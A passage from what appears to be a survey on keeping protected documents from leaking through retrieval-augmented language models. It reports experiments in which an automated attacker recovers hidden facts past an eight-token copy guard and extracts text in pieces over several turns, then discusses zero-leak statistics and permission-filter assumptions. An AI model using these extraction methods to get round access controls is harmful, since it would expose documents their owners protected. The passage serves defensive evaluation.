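The survey's own experiment shows that a defence can succeed completely on one measure and fail on another. It used 192 Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, with three hidden facts to recover from each. The defence was a guard that compared each answer with the protected documents and removed any run of eight tokens that appeared in both. An automated attacker had three queries per document and based each new query on the released text, the refusals and the gaps left by the guard.

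The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 40 documents that users were not allowed to quote. Users could still read some of them, and a permission filter removed the rest. The summarising prompt told the model to answer in its own words.

| Protection | Copied 20 tokens in a row | Hidden facts recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Guard | 0% | 48.3% |
| Guard and summarising prompt | 0% | 39.2% |
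| Guard and permission filter | 0% | 22.5% |

The zeros were almost inevitable because any run of 20 tokens contains 13 overlapping runs of eight, which the guard removes. Facts still leaked because a fact can be much shorter than eight tokens or appear in different words. For example, "Discount: 13.7%" would pass such a guard.

With the guard on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three, so a test that stopped after two queries would have greatly overstated the guard's protection.

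The 48.3% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 36.7% to 60.8%. The model may also have known some of the facts already, since it revealed 62.7% of those from Wikipedia but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers. Still, the documents evidently supplied many of them. In a related test without the guard, the share of facts the attacker recovered was 43.3 percentage points higher when the source document was in the prompt.

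A guard that checks each reply separately can also miss copying spread over a conversation. In another attack, the user asked for the text in pieces over four turns. Without a guard, Phi-4-14B copied from 52 documents. With the per-reply guard, 7.7% of those documents still yielded a run of 20 copied tokens when the attacker joined the pieces. A guard that tracked the whole session prevented all of these leaks.

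### What zero leaks means

If each query leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leak in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 1,000 tests, p is about 0.3%. If the true leak rate were higher, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of catching at least one leak. But a rate just below 0.3% remains possible, and it would produce about 300 leaks over 100,000 similar queries.

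| Tests with no leaks | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Leaks at that rate in 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7,200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Li and colleagues report their zero leaks in 40 English documents this way, as a rate of up to 6.3%. (Their approximation gives a slightly lower limit than the exact formula.) Chance also affects comparisons between filters. A filter that leaks on 0.2% of queries would get through a 1,000-query test without a leak about one time in seven, since 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.135. So when *Beyond Similarity Search* found 0.2% leakage with one filter and none with another in 1,000 queries each, the counts alone were weak evidence of a difference.

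The tests also have to be independent. If a tester asks 50 versions of a question about each of 20 planted records, and a leak depends mainly on whether the record has the right label, the 1,000 questions amount to only 20 trials. The limit is then about 14%, not 0.3%. Li and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting each document once, even though they asked three versions of each question.

The limit also applies only to queries like the ones tested. For example, testing with a thousand polite questions from staff sets no limit on leaks to someone trying to extract a file.

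### Guarantees that follow from the design

A permission filter inside the search can support a stronger conclusion. If the database returns only passages whose list of readers includes the user, the wording of a question can't change which passages are permitted. This holds for questions nobody has tested, and so it doesn't depend on a sample. It does depend on several assumptions:

- **Every passage has the right label.** In the survey's experiment, 12.5% of forbidden documents got through when their labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open. None did when it treated them as closed, at a small cost in answer quality. Neither setting helps with a wrong label.
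- **The system knows who is asking.** In two preview versions of Azure AI Search from 2025, Microsoft's service could return every document if an application failed to pass on the user's identity. Since November 2025, it has withheld protected documents in that case.
- **The permissions are current.** The guarantee applies to the copy of the permissions in the index, which may lag behind the original.
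- **Every route to the text includes the check.** Caches, saved conversations and links in a knowledge graph can all bypass it.
- **The check is complete, and refuses access if it fails.** Azure AI Search returns an error if it can't evaluate permissions. But it supports at most 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that it might not enforce entries beyond that limit.

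Testing is still necessary, but its main purpose is now to check these assumptions. The company can check some of them in full instead of sampling. A program can compare the label on every passage in the index with the permissions on the original file, and if it finds no mismatch, there is none at that moment. The tester can then concentrate on cases such as a missing identity, a failed permission service and a file with more than 1,000 entries.

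There is no such guarantee for a language model that screens questions, masks names or decides what to leave out of an answer. The company has to estimate the model's error rate from samples, and do so again whenever the model or the prompt changes.
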